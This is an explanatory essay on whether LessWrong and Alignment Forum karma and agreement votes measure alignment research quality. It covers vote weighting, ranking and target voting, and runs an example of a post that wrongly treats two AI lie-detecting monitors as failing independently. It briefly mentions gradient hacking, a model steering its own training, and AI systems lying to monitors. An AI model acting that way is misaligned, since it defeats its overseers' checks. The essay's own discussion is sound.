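# Karma and agreement voting as signals of alignment research quality

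## What would it mean for votes to track the quality of research?

LessWrong is a public website where people post essays and research, comment on them and vote them up or down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason well, and his writing attracted many readers who also cared about artificial intelligence. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, for research on how to make very powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The work includes mathematical models of agents, experiments on machine-learning systems and arguments about strategy. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to the team's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021).

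LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, and anything posted on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. Between 50 and 100 members can post to the Forum directly or promote a LessWrong post to it. Everyone else submits work and waits up to three days for a decision. Each post's karma score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, with some users' votes counting for more. Work on the Forum also has a separate score, Alignment Forum karma.

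Much alignment research appears on these sites instead of in journals, as the Forum's builders intended. They argued that a well-designed forum now gave a young field its best chance of developing good standards, even if journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking to one another. Their reasons were immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", by which they meant peer review. At launch, they hoped this review would be faster and more comprehensive than a journal could provide.

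Some of the work also has no suitable outlet other than forum posts. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, announced a peer-reviewed journal for research that needs stricter assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it improves no score on a standard benchmark. Other researchers now cite the posts as literature. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) credits an October 2019 LessWrong post with coining "gradient hacking", the term for a model steering its own training.

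The builders were right about speed, but their claim to fuller review looks weaker. In its April 2026 plans, the Alignment Journal's team described feedback on informally published research, including forum posts, as extremely uneven, often with no deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". Founders of a journal have an obvious reason to find fault with forums, but *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* (2026), a plan for a team to repeat published experiments, makes much the same complaint. It argues that debate in the comments can replace review only if outsiders engage with a paper closely enough to confirm its findings or discover its limits, which it considers unrealistic.

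A vote also differs from a referee's report. An editor picks a referee for expertise, and the referee is supposed to read the whole paper and give reasons. Voters choose which posts to vote on, may stop reading after the summary, and give no reasons. Several hundred votes combined may or may not be a better guide to quality than two referees' reports, but combining them doesn't by itself make them a form of review.

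For some authors, though, votes are most of the feedback they get. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* gives a first-hand account of being self-employed, setting one's own research agenda, and publishing most of the work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A researcher with no supervisor or employer to point out a flawed step in an argument has to rely on votes, which start arriving with the first readers, and on comments, if anyone writes them. The Forum's team advises newcomers to write up their thoughts and share them on LessWrong "to get feedback", and it uses the reaction there to help decide what the Forum will accept.

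LessWrong's software also keeps posts with more karma near the top of the front page for longer, and it limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. Yet the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) tells new users that quick downvotes don't mean they are bad or unwelcome. More probably, they have broken a local norm or lack background knowledge that regular readers expect. The people who run the voting system therefore regard a low score as ambiguous, and a high score may be no easier to interpret.

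### Correctness, other virtues and appeal

Suppose an independent researcher writes a post about catching AI systems that lie. She has two automated monitors, each of which misses one lie in ten. She argues that only one lie in a hundred would get past both, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and she uses this result to sketch a cheap plan for deploying powerful models safely. The writing is clear, the diagram is good and the conclusion is hopeful. The post receives 150 karma.

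Most readers overlook an error in the argument. Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the monitors miss lies independently. Hers learned from the same data and tend to miss the same lies. If they miss exactly the same ones, the pair still lets through one lie in ten, just as one monitor would alone.

Whether a post is good depends on which quality one has in mind. The editors of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in 2026, judge submissions on separate criteria. Correctness means that the claims deserve belief, with accurate calculations, sound arguments, and caveats as prominent as their seriousness warrants. Insight means advancing the principled understanding of intelligent systems. Value is a demanding criterion, since the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors don't insist on strict novelty,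 and a good synthesis of known results can pass.

The two-monitor post fails on correctness. Its subject is important, because any AI developer would want to know of a cheap way to cut missed lies tenfold. It may be novel. It is also extremely clear, which makes readers less likely to notice the bad step but gives a sceptic a specific line to attack. Appeal is how much readers like the work, whether or not it is correct. A post can have appeal because it is important and clear, but also because its conclusion is welcome or its author is famous.

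LessWrong's guidance does not settle which of these karma should measure. The team asks users to upvote when they "want to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less. By that standard the 150 points are not a mistake, since many sensible people would like more posts on cheap monitoring that are this well written. But the same guide describes the front page as a balance between recency and quality, "as indicated by karma score". The site therefore treats votes about what users want to see as a measure of quality. LessWrong has since added a separate agreement vote to comments, which does not affect karma.

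Arguments about karma tend to stall when people don't say what they mean by quality. After *Forum karma overrates some posts* appeared on the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter reasonably objected that the case rested on a mostly unstated opinion that the high-karma posts were not the best ones. High karma could be close to the right measure of usefulness to a broad readership, but it could be a bad measure of correctness. For an author working alone, correctness matters most, since she can judge whether her topic is important but cannot easily see her own mistakes.

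### Reliable, valid and correlated

Any measure has to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight.

If two separate crowds of LessWrong readers voted on the two-monitor post without seeing each other's votes, and one gave it 150 karma and the other 145, karma would look reliable, at least for this post. Both crowds would still have liked the post and missed its bad step, so karma may be a valid measure of appeal but not of correctness. If the second crowd instead gave it 20, karma would be unreliable because a large part of the score was luck, and that part couldn't track either appeal or correctness.

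The same distinction applies to experiments. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* points out that rerunning a paper's code should reproduce its statistics almost trivially, but that this doesn't show that the effect is real. The finding may hold for only one model, or the researchers may have compared their method with a badly built baseline.

To put a figure on how well karma tracks something else, researchers usually report a correlation, written r. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together in a straight line. At 1 every point lies on a rising line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. For karma x and some other measure y, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

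r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator multiplies each post's differences from the average on the two measures, then adds up these products. A post's product is positive when the post is above average on both measures or below average on both, and negative when it is above average on one and below on the other. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

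Four imaginary posts have 30, 60, 90 and 120 karma, and a careful referee marks them 1, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10 for correctness. The correlation, r, is about 0.95. Adding the two-monitor post, with 150 karma and a mark of 2, makes the average karma 90 and the average mark 5. Multiplying each post's deviations from these averages gives 240, −30, 0, 120 and −180, which sum to 150. Dividing by the denominator of the correlation formula (about 643) gives r = 0.23. One popular but incorrect post has greatly weakened the correlation, so correlations based on a handful of posts can be misleading.

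Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other explains. In the example, including the fifth post lowers r² from 0.90 to 0.05, so karma then accounts for about 5% of the variation in correctness. Squaring r also shows that middling correlations are weaker than they sound, since an r of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. A high r between karma and some later score would not show that either measures correctness, because both could be measuring appeal.

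Reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the standard mathematics of measurement, a score's correlation with any other measure can be at most the square root of its correlation with a repeat of itself, provided the random error in the score is unrelated to the other measure. If the two separate crowds voted on the same hundred posts and their scores correlated at 0.49, karma's correlation with correctness could be at most 0.7, however good the voters' judgement.

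### What evidence could answer the question

A randomised experiment on voting can roughly approximate showing the same post to two separate copies of LessWrong. Researchers give an extra early vote to randomly chosen comments, then compare their final scores with those of comments they left alone. Because the comments were chosen at random, a consistent gap between the two groups must come from the extra vote and not from the writing. Such a gap would reveal herding, in which people follow earlier votes as well as their own judgement. The experiment bears most directly on the reliability of scores, because it can show that they depend partly on luck without anyone checking whether the comments were true.

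Later judgements come closer to measuring a post's quality. In LessWrong's Annual Review, users reassess posts that are at least a year old, so others have had time to question the findings. But many of these users also voted the first time and may well remember the score. Formal publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated published studies from the social and behavioural sciences and found that the median effect, expressed as r, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. The replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success. So when karma disagrees with a later, more formal verdict, that doesn't always mean karma was wrong.

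The most direct evidence comes from experts who check the reasoning in popular posts. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, did this in *rohinmshah's shortform*, a thread on the EA Forum. He listed posts from that site and LessWrong as examples of problems in reasoning, graded by how clear each case was, and concluded that readers can't rely on karma alone as a strong signal of sound reasoning. Such examples show that posts with bad arguments can get high karma, but not how often this happens, because they were chosen for their flaws.

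They also lack a comparison group. Suppose an expert finds serious errors in three of ten high-karma posts. If three of ten low-karma posts have equally serious errors, karma carried no information about correctness. If eight do, it carried a lot. A fair test needs posts from the whole range of scores and, ideally, a checker who can't see the karma.

Checkers can go further with experimental work by rerunning the experiments. In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship to replicate AI safety papers. Some of the results held up on newer models, including those from Google's experiments on whether an overseer can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The two-monitor post has no code to rerun, so its error will come to light only if a reader questions the multiplication and asks whether the two monitors fail together.

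## How is a karma score made, and whose votes count most?

The imaginary two-monitor post could reach 150 karma with 50 votes. Suppose ten users with 10,000 karma each gave it strong upvotes worth 9 points, twenty regulars gave normal upvotes worth 2, and twenty newcomers gave normal upvotes worth 1. The total would be 90 + 40 + 20 = 150. If the regulars and newcomers had all spotted the faulty multiplication and downvoted instead, the post would still have 30 points, so its score depends a good deal on how carefully the ten high-karma users read it.

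### From clicks to points

The software upvotes each new post on its author's behalf, and a commenter on Max Harms's *Improving on the Karma System* (2021) pointed out that this gives high-karma authors a head start. On the EA Forum, which runs the same software, one post with two authors began with a strong upvote from each, for a total of 8 or 9 points. When LessWrong introduced strong votes, comments also began with a strong upvote from their writer. One user objected that most comments get few other votes, so a typical score reflected who wrote the comment more than what others thought of it.

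Readers then add or subtract points. A single click casts a normal vote. Holding the button down, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote. The voter's own karma, which is the total across everything they have posted, determines how many points the vote is worth. The LessWrong developer jimrandomh and several co-writers list these weights:

| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
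|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Downvotes subtract the same amounts. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* has an identical table. Some older descriptions give 3 points as the maximum for a normal vote, but LessWrong lowered it to 2 in February 2020.

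Vote power grows much more slowly than karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down instead of clicking, is worth 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 13 at 100,000. A user with a thousand times the karma therefore has a little over four times the voting power. Users with less than 10 karma gain nothing by casting a strong vote. For everyone else, the type of vote can matter more than karma. A strong vote from a user with 100 karma moves a score by 3 points, while a normal vote from a user with 10,000 karma moves it by 2.

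### What the total leaves out

Twenty normal upvotes from newcomers give a post 20 points, while three strong upvotes from users with 10,000 karma give a post 27. A reader who sees only the scores would think the second post was better received, though far fewer people voted for it.

Readers can see part of the difference by hovering over the score, which shows the number of votes. The first post has 20 points from 20 votes, and the second has 27 from 3. An average of 9 points a vote can only come from strong votes by experienced users. A low average is harder to interpret. Six points from six votes could come from six newcomers' upvotes, or from one strong upvote by a user with 10,000 karma, one normal upvote by a newcomer and four newcomers' downvotes (9 + 1 − 4 = 6). In the second case, four of the six voters may have found a mistake, which the author would want to know.

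The developers decided against showing upvotes and downvotes separately. The old LessWrong had displayed the percentage of positive votes, and one user recalled that seeing unexplained downvotes on a good post had made the site feel hostile. The developers also worried that writers would try to get as many people as possible to react, which they expected to favour clickbait and posts that nobody could object to. As a result, a score near zero looks the same whether readers were indifferent or sharply divided, as Harms complained.

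### Karma, age and the front page

LessWrong's list of latest posts ranks them by karma and age. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, it uses the formula of Hacker News, a technology news site, which *How ranking works* (2013) reports as:

ranking value = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

On LessWrong, karma takes the place of votes. Because the exponent in the numerator is below 1, each further point helps slightly less than the one before. The larger exponent in the denominator makes the ranking value fall quickly with age. Between 22 and 46 hours after publication, the age term doubles from 24 to 48, which divides the ranking value by about 3.5. A post with 51 points at 22 hours would need about 239 at 46 hours to keep the same value. For posts about a day old, having 27 points instead of 20 offsets roughly three and a half hours of age. LessWrong may have set its own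 constants, so these figures are only illustrative, but under any formula of this shape early points help most, because they raise a post while its age still counts for little, and the higher position brings more potential voters.

Moderators' choices and readers' settings also affect how many people see a post. By default, the list includes only posts that moderators have classed as "Frontpage", which are broadly relevant and not tied to the news. One author estimated that a post without that label gets about half the karma it otherwise would. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to feature as "Curated" and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom usually open the message. A high score can therefore partly reflect a moderator's choice. The default settings also treat posts tagged "Rationality" or "World Modeling" as if they had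 10 extra karma, so an alignment post with neither tag needs 10 more karma to hold the same place. The team made this change when AI posts threatened to crowd out everything else.

The team later made a mixed list the default for logged-in users (*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*). Half the entries still come from the karma-and-age ranking, and a commercial recommendation engine picks the rest using data on what each user has clicked, read and voted on. The first version raised clicks by 20–30% over a control group, mostly by showing people clickbait. The developers responded by making half of the recommendations posts more than a year old and preventing the same ones from reappearing constantly. Votes had not helped them much in filtering out clickbait, because people rarely voted and seemed to vote readily on clickbait too. This was a developer's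 reading of the site's data, not a formal study, but it suggests that even on LessWrong, votes partly depend on how attractive a post's title is.

### From Reddit's rules to strong votes

Programmers built the first LessWrong in 2008 by copying Reddit's code, including its voting system. Oliver Habryka and others rebuilt the site from scratch in 2017 but kept karma. By Harms's account, they valued it because newcomers already understood it, voting took little effort, and everyone could see from a public number what the community thought was good. Points also encouraged people to write.

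In 2018 the team tested strong votes on a development site, where normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15. The team wanted scores to reward work that thoughtful people considered really good, rather than just count how many people liked it.

The developers also wanted the people who had contributed most to the site's ideas to have more say, with enough steps in the scale to distinguish a long-standing contributor from someone who had been there only a few months. They tried several logarithmic scales and chose the exact weights simply because they "felt right". A user's vote gained roughly one point of weight each time their karma doubled.

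The team set no quota on strong votes, hoping that goodwill and the minor inconvenience of holding down a button would keep them rare. Some testers thought that if restraint were only a custom, people who ignored it would gain more influence than those who followed it. The team was reluctant to punish heavy use because that would mean discussing people's votes in public, and it wanted voters to judge independently without having to defend themselves.

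### The separate score on the Alignment Forum

A post that appears on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum has a separate karma score for each site. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores, even if they vote on LessWrong. Anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. LessWrong displays both scores, with the Alignment Forum score next to a Greek omega (Ω), while the Alignment Forum displays only its own.

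Suppose the two-monitor post has 150 karma on LessWrong and 40 on the Alignment Forum. The specialists' votes count toward both scores, so its author can't treat them as separate signs of approval from the public and from specialists. The scores would tend to rise together even if the two groups' opinions were unrelated. She can learn more by comparing her post with others that have 150 karma on LessWrong. If those usually have twice as much Alignment Forum karma as hers, the forum's members may have liked hers less, or few of them may have read it.

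The smaller group of voters probably knows more about alignment, but membership also depends partly on shared taste. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member. The Forum is likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work. If those members share a blind spot, such as too much trust in a fashionable method, the people they admit may well have it too.

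### Should experienced users' votes count for more?

Weighting gives some protection against fake accounts. A new account's vote counts for only 1 point, even if it is a strong vote, so nine new accounts are needed to match one strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma. This protection is weak because an account needs only 100 karma to cast a 3-point strong vote. The site therefore also bans voting with duplicate accounts, and moderators can remove a user's ability to vote and reverse their past votes.

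Weighted voting also helps LessWrong's regulars keep more of their influence when a post suddenly attracts outsiders. On Reddit, the top posts in a specialist community are often those that reached the general front page and collected votes from people who had never visited the community before. One of LessWrong's developers has said that weighted voting seemed to have helped the most of anything he worked on there, though he still called it messy.

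Czynski's *weighted voting delenda est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed") takes the opposite view. It argues that readers already give extra credit to what respected people write, and that weighted votes extend that credit to whatever those people endorse. Czynski grants that most readers know a famous user can be wrong, but says each reader expects the others to treat a high score as authoritative, and so goes along with it. Czynski compares this to a party game in which players score by writing the same answers as everyone else. If asked for insects, they should write "spider", even though they all know a spider isn't one. A reader can hide the scores but can't stop others from relying on them.

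A member of the site team replied that the system had not shut newcomers out. He said several writers had arrived unknown, earned a reputation with excellent posts and gone on to shape the site, including the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo. He also saw very little internal politicking and few attempts by organised groups to swing votes. This is some evidence that newcomers can gain influence, but his examples are all people who succeeded, so they leave out any newcomers who left after their posts got little karma.

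Another commenter pointed out that Czynski had offered no evidence that high-karma users judge worse than others, or that posts they approve of crowd out more valuable work from outside. Weighting does harm if either is true, but if high-karma users judge better, the gain in accuracy could outweigh the influence of social proof. A third participant, who believed he had been the first to propose weighted voting for LessWrong, was embarrassed not to have foreseen the problem. He now considered it a big downside, though not necessarily a decisive one.

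The argument depends on whether karma measures judgement, and there are reasons to doubt that it does so well. A user can reach 10,000 karma with fifty posts at 200 points each or with a thousand comments at 10, and either way gets a 9-point strong vote. People with time to comment every day gain vote power faster than a busy academic who visits twice a year. Vote power also doesn't depend on what the points were for, so someone who earned 10,000 karma with essays about habits and meetups can cast the same 9-point vote on a proof about reward functions.

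The Effective Altruism Forum has had the same dispute. In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. His own strong vote was worth 6 points, against 2 for a user with between 10 and 100 karma. He feared a loop in which people with popular views earn karma, use their added vote power to reward others who share those views, and push dissenting posts down. A defender answered that weighted votes kept moderation manageable. He usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero, and he didn't see strong downvotes mostly burying good work. Others pointed out that volunteers moderate Reddit's Excel community, which is busier than the Forum. One respondent, whose own strong vote was worth 8 points, favoured scaling votes by karma but wanted strong votes to top out at 4 or 5.

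A powerful vote matters most when there are few others. Suppose an unknown researcher's first post has 4 points, one automatic and three from newcomers' upvotes. One strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma takes it to −5. In the discussion of TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* (2026), a developer explained that LessWrong hides a post at that level by default, even from the page that lists everything. He often "rescues" posts and comments that seem to have suffered an unfair early downvote by giving them a strong upvote he wouldn't otherwise think they deserved. He frequently withdraws it once other people have voted. This saves some good work, but only if he happens to notice it. He also wondered whether the software should require at least two downvotes before it collapses a comment.

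Strong votes can also reveal who cast them. If two people are arguing in a quiet thread and one comment loses 9 points at once, its writer can probably guess who did it. A tester raised this in 2018 and suggested capping strong votes at about 5 points. The same tester felt that a powerful vote was almost a disadvantage because it was uncomfortable to use. Several high-karma users have since said that they cast fewer strong votes as their vote power grew, especially on comments, where 10 points can outweigh everyone else's votes. If that is typical, the most experienced users have less influence in practice than the table suggests, and people who use strong votes more freely have more.

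### Voting towards a target

Some voters look at the current score and vote according to whether they think it is too high or too low. One LessWrong user described strongly downvoting a post that he thought was good but overrated, and that he would have upvoted if its karma had been lower. In *Improving on the Karma System*, Harms proposed replacing karma with ratings out of five stars. A reader warned in the comments that people who thought a two-star comment deserved three and a half would give it five, to offset the low ratings from others.

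Voting towards a target score makes scores much harder to compare. A hundred readers with 1-point votes might all think a post deserves 20 points. If they all upvote it regardless of its current score, it ends up with 100. If they vote towards their target, the first twenty upvote it and the other eighty do nothing. Their opinion of the post is the same in both cases, but one score is five times the other. The number of votes doesn't correct for this, because it also stops at 20.

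A LessWrong developer, speaking for himself, defended voting towards a target score as a sensible reading of the site's advice to upvote what you want to see more of. If a clever joke already has plenty of points, he may not want more jokes at the expense of substantial comments. He also feared that if everyone ignored the current score, mildly bad comments would sink to −80, which would make the site feel punishing. During the 2018 test, a developer had also argued for target voting, using the example of a pretty good comment and a great one. If a hundred identical readers upvote both, each comment gets 100 points, and the scores don't show that one is better. He granted that votes of different sizes could help, but if everyone voted by how good a comment was, the total would still depend more on how many people saw it than on its quality. Voters with a target in mind stop once the score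 looks right, so a post that ten times as many people see doesn't automatically get ten times the karma.

Critics replied that readers' opinions vary too much for every mildly bad comment to end up at −80. They also warned that if half the readers think a post is brilliant and the other half think it deserves no karma, the second half could keep pulling it back towards zero. The user who had downvoted the merely good post said he wouldn't do that, because when he gets nothing from a post, he usually assumes it may have helped someone else and doesn't vote.

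Like herding, voting towards a target makes later votes depend on earlier ones, but it pulls extreme scores back instead of pushing them further out. It can also make a score fall even though nobody has changed their mind about the work. For example, the developer sometimes takes back an upvote he gave a joke at 5 karma after it climbs to 70, although he still finds it funny.

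## What does the agreement vote measure?

A single karma vote combines several judgments. If a reader finds a comment useful but wrong, the writer learns little from whether the reader upvotes it, downvotes it or doesn't vote. Since June 2022, LessWrong readers have been able to cast a second vote on comments to show whether they agree. This is the closest the site has to a vote on correctness, though some users argued from the start that it measures something else.

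### From one thread to the whole site

The developers first tried the second vote in the comments on a single post by the user jessicata, with her permission. The post dealt with painful events in the lives of named people, and such threads had tended to go badly under ordinary voting. One reader objected that the subject was too serious for an experiment. Each comment had an "overall" vote and an "agreement" vote, and readers used the two differently from the first day. One reader cast many more agreement votes than overall votes because many comments seemed only OK but still took a position. Another was reluctant to agree with anything because the comments mostly described conversations this reader hadn't heard.

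In January 2022 the developer jimrandomh (2022) tried a more ambitious system in *Open Thread*, adding four axes to the usual karma vote: true or false, hits the mark or misses the point, clear or muddled, and seeks truth or seeks conflict. Readers could also attach emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. The ballot was partly a teaching device, since anyone who opened it would see what the site's team thought made a comment good or bad, even if they never voted.

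The highest-scoring reply came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who was "closest to 'hate it'". He thought the extra axes slowed down voting and reading, and gave readers little information they couldn't get from the comment itself. MondSemmel complained that truth, aim, clarity and truth-seeking were too closely correlated with each other and with karma to justify separate axes. Another user thought the axes could help newcomers, who often get no replies and can't learn much from an occasional downvote.

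The team settled on two votes. By June it had tried them on more than fifteen threads, and on 24 June 2022 Ben Pace announced that every new comment thread would have them. The next day, *"Two-factor" voting* (david_reinstein, 2022) proposed the same system for the EA Forum, while noting that LessWrong users had given it mixed reviews. The EA Forum's team had meant to test it on posts whose authors opted in, but this went so slowly that they turned it on for all new comment threads in September 2022.

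### What the votes ask and what they change

Readers still use the karma vote to show whether they want to see more or fewer comments of that sort. They use the agreement vote to show whether they agree with what the comment says. The agreement vote doesn't change the writer's karma and, by design, doesn't move the comment up or down the thread. Both votes have normal and strong versions, so a reader has five options on each, counting no vote, and 25 combinations in total. The automatic upvote on a new comment counts only towards karma, but writers can also cast an agreement vote on their own comments.

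Agreement votes are weighted by vote power, as karma votes are. During the first trial, a user was unpleasantly surprised when one click on "agree" raised the total by two, because they had assumed the total was a count of people. In the launch thread, a single vote took one comment's agreement score to −10.

The EA Forum later ended swings of that size. In August 2023 it combined agreement votes on comments with a set of reaction icons, and *Forum feature update* announced that users could no longer strongly agree or disagree. Since a normal vote there is worth at most 2 points, its agreement scores are now closer to counting every voter equally.

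### Four combinations of karma and agreement

One LessWrong regular's comments often got many votes but a middling score. He hoped the new agreement vote would show whether readers were split over his claims or over whether his comments belonged on the site. The vote can help with that, but some combinations of karma and agreement scores are much more informative than others.

The developers most wanted to make visible the comments that have high karma but negative agreement. One example came in response to the EA Forum's announcement of the feature. A user wrote that it was confusing, and that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something but wanting more people to see it. Readers promptly upvoted the comment and disagreed with it. One explained that it was a sensible, good-faith argument for a view they didn't hold. The commenter enjoyed the irony but still thought both votes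 would go the same way in the vast majority of cases.

Low karma with positive agreement usually means that a comment is true but trivial, off topic or unkind. During the first trial, someone posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!" to create an example. Another user replied that most people there would agree with the comment but that it deserved a downvote because it added nothing. It also deserved an upvote as a useful demonstration of the voting system, but upvoting it would ruin the demonstration.

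When a comment has high karma and high agreement, readers may have judged it to be useful and, separately, to be right. They may also have upvoted it because it said what they already believed. Similarly, a researcher whose comment has −10 karma and −10 agreement can't tell whether people downvoted it because they reject her view or because she argued it badly.

One user of both sites therefore asked for a way to find comments with unusually high karma and unusually strong disagreement. He argued that agreement normally inflates karma, so readers are more likely to have learned something from a comment that earns karma despite disagreement. His examples were two comments he had found very helpful, one by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, which he disagreed with, and one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which he strongly disagreed with. His argument rules out the simplest kind of bias,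 people upvoting what they agree with. It doesn't rule out readers upvoting a comment because Paul Christiano wrote it, or establish that the people who upvoted were the ones who disagreed.

### Plus eight, minus nine

Duncan Sabien, a prolific LessWrong writer and the new system's most persistent critic in the launch thread, described seeing +8 karma and −9 agreement on one of his own comments. He couldn't tell whether people thought the comment was good but wrong, or whether different people had voted on each score. He found this more discouraging than an ordinary downvote.

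He was right that the two totals can't answer his question. Suppose every vote is worth 1 point and there is no automatic upvote. If eight readers upvote a comment and disagree with it, and a ninth only disagrees, it scores +8 for karma and −9 for agreement. The scores are the same if eight readers upvote without voting on agreement and nine others disagree without voting on karma. Only in the first case did readers value a comment they thought was wrong.

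Vote power makes the −9 still harder to interpret, and knowing how many people voted doesn't always help. If ten newcomers disagree and one agrees, the total is −9 from eleven votes. The total and the number of votes are the same if nine newcomers agree and two users with 10,000 karma strongly disagree, because each strong vote counts for 9 (9 − 18 = −9).

GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, handles this better by showing the ratio of people who agreed to people who disagreed. The weighted total appears only when a reader hovers over the ratio. The two comments would appear as 1:10 and 9:2. A ratio doesn't show how strongly people hold their opinions, but that loss is acceptable for an author who wants to know how many readers think she is wrong.

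Small samples remain a problem however the votes are displayed. An EA Forum user who wanted percentages noted that 75% agreement from four voters means much less than 75% from forty, and suggested adding five imaginary votes on each side before calculating. Three out of four would then become 8 out of 14, or 57%, while thirty out of forty would become 35 out of 50, or 70%. The imaginary votes move every comment's percentage towards 50%, but their effect shrinks as real votes are added.

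### Is agreeing the same as judging something true?

Sabien objected mainly to the label "agree". He had wanted one vote on whether a comment was a good contribution and another on whether its claims were true. He argued that "agree" doesn't train people to separate their sense of what is true from their wish to promote a comment. He also expected the score to be a repeated reminder to unusual thinkers that they weren't like everyone else. He proposed a single control, shaped like a compass rose, that would record both judgements with one click, so that nobody could vote on a comment's merit without also taking a position on its truth.

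Defenders thought he was making too much of the wording. One regarded "agree" and "true" as nearly equivalent and was happy for the site to ask outright, in the explanatory text, whether the comment's content was true. Another already read the button that way and compared it to a rougher, quicker version of a feature on Arbital, an earlier website where users could assign a probability to a claim.

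Agreeing with a statement is sometimes different from thinking it is true. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader may disagree because they don't see one, without thinking the writer is lying. Alignment comments contain many such statements. "I find this threat model compelling" is true if the writer does find it compelling, so a vote on its truth would be pointless, but an agreement vote works as a small poll of whether readers find it compelling too.

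The same dispute had already come up in the January test, where the label was "true". MikkW wanted "agree" instead, because it felt wrong to call an honest account of someone's perspective false. John_Maxwell pointed out that agreement depends on the reader as well as the comment, while a vote of "false" implies that the voter knows better than the writer. He suspected that the writer usually knew better, since he put less thought into his votes than into his comments. hamnox disagreed, arguing that agreement was useful for quick polls, but that a comment's quality depended on its truth, which a poll shouldn't replace.

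hamnox was right about what matters, but Maxwell's point is the more important one for anyone reading a score. Changing the label to "true" would change what the site asks people to do, and might make some of them more careful. It would not give them any way of checking. Readers can only report what they believe, and "agree" describes that report accurately. One participant in the launch thread went further and argued that designers can't control what votes mean at all, because voters and readers will interpret them differently and those interpretations will drift. He expected any such system to measure nothing finer than approval and disapproval.

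Agreement votes are even harder to interpret when a comment contains several claims. One EA Forum comment suggested nudging Jeff Bezos to fund causes besides climate change, which the commenter considered important but far from neglected. It had 9 karma from 11 votes and an agreement score of 2 from 7 votes. Another user took this as a sign of bad voting, since nearly everyone in the movement accepted the point about climate change. Then someone explained that they disliked unsolicited approaches to billionaires, and the user conceded that the disagreement might have been about that. The agreement score covered both claims, so it couldn't show which one people rejected.

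### Objections to splitting the vote

Some users disliked having separate karma and agreement votes. One had always voted by roughly multiplying how glad he was that a comment existed by how much he agreed with it. He thought the result was a better guide to what others should read, because he would rather recommend true comments than false ones. A defender of the separation replied that surprising arguments deserve more prominence than familiar opinions when people are exploring a topic, but that readers want the right answer at the top when someone has asked a question. The defender expected readers to upvote correct answers anyway, and worried that ranking by agreement would turn comment sections into lists of what the audience already believed.

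The system also gives people who want to promote an opinion a reason to ignore the voting instructions. As one user observed, only karma affects visibility, so anyone who wants a view to spread should keep upvoting it. Readers who disagree with a view can use the agreement vote to show it, but they can still cast a karma downvote for the same reason.

Others found the two judgements hard to separate. One user couldn't distinguish "this is the sort of thing I want to see" from "I agree", and felt confused with every vote. Another resented having to make two decisions per comment and planned to use only the karma button. But some users mainly liked being able to skip one of the votes. A reader can upvote a specialist's explanation in an unfamiliar field without claiming to know whether it is correct. Sabien's compass rose would have removed that option. The option matters a lot for technical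 alignment work, because a reader who can follow the prose of a proof but not the proof itself should be able to upvote it and leave agreement blank. It is hard to know how many readers do this, since a blank vote leaves no trace.

The objection most relevant to research feedback was that a button makes it too easy to disagree without explaining why. One user said that under the old system he had to write a comment to disagree, which forced him to work out exactly what he disagreed with. He expected that clicking "disagree" would satisfy the urge to express disagreement. *Lauren Maria's Shortform* later made the same complaint about the EA Forum.

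Neither site has published a comparison of the number of written objections before and after the change, so nobody knows how often a vote replaces a written objection. Losing a written objection would hurt the two-monitor post's author. If she defended her multiplication in a comment and got −6 agreement, she would know that people disagreed but not why, whereas one sentence about shared training data would tell her what to fix. But many people who click "disagree" would never have written that sentence, and without the vote she wouldn't know they disagreed.

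### Do the two scores move together?

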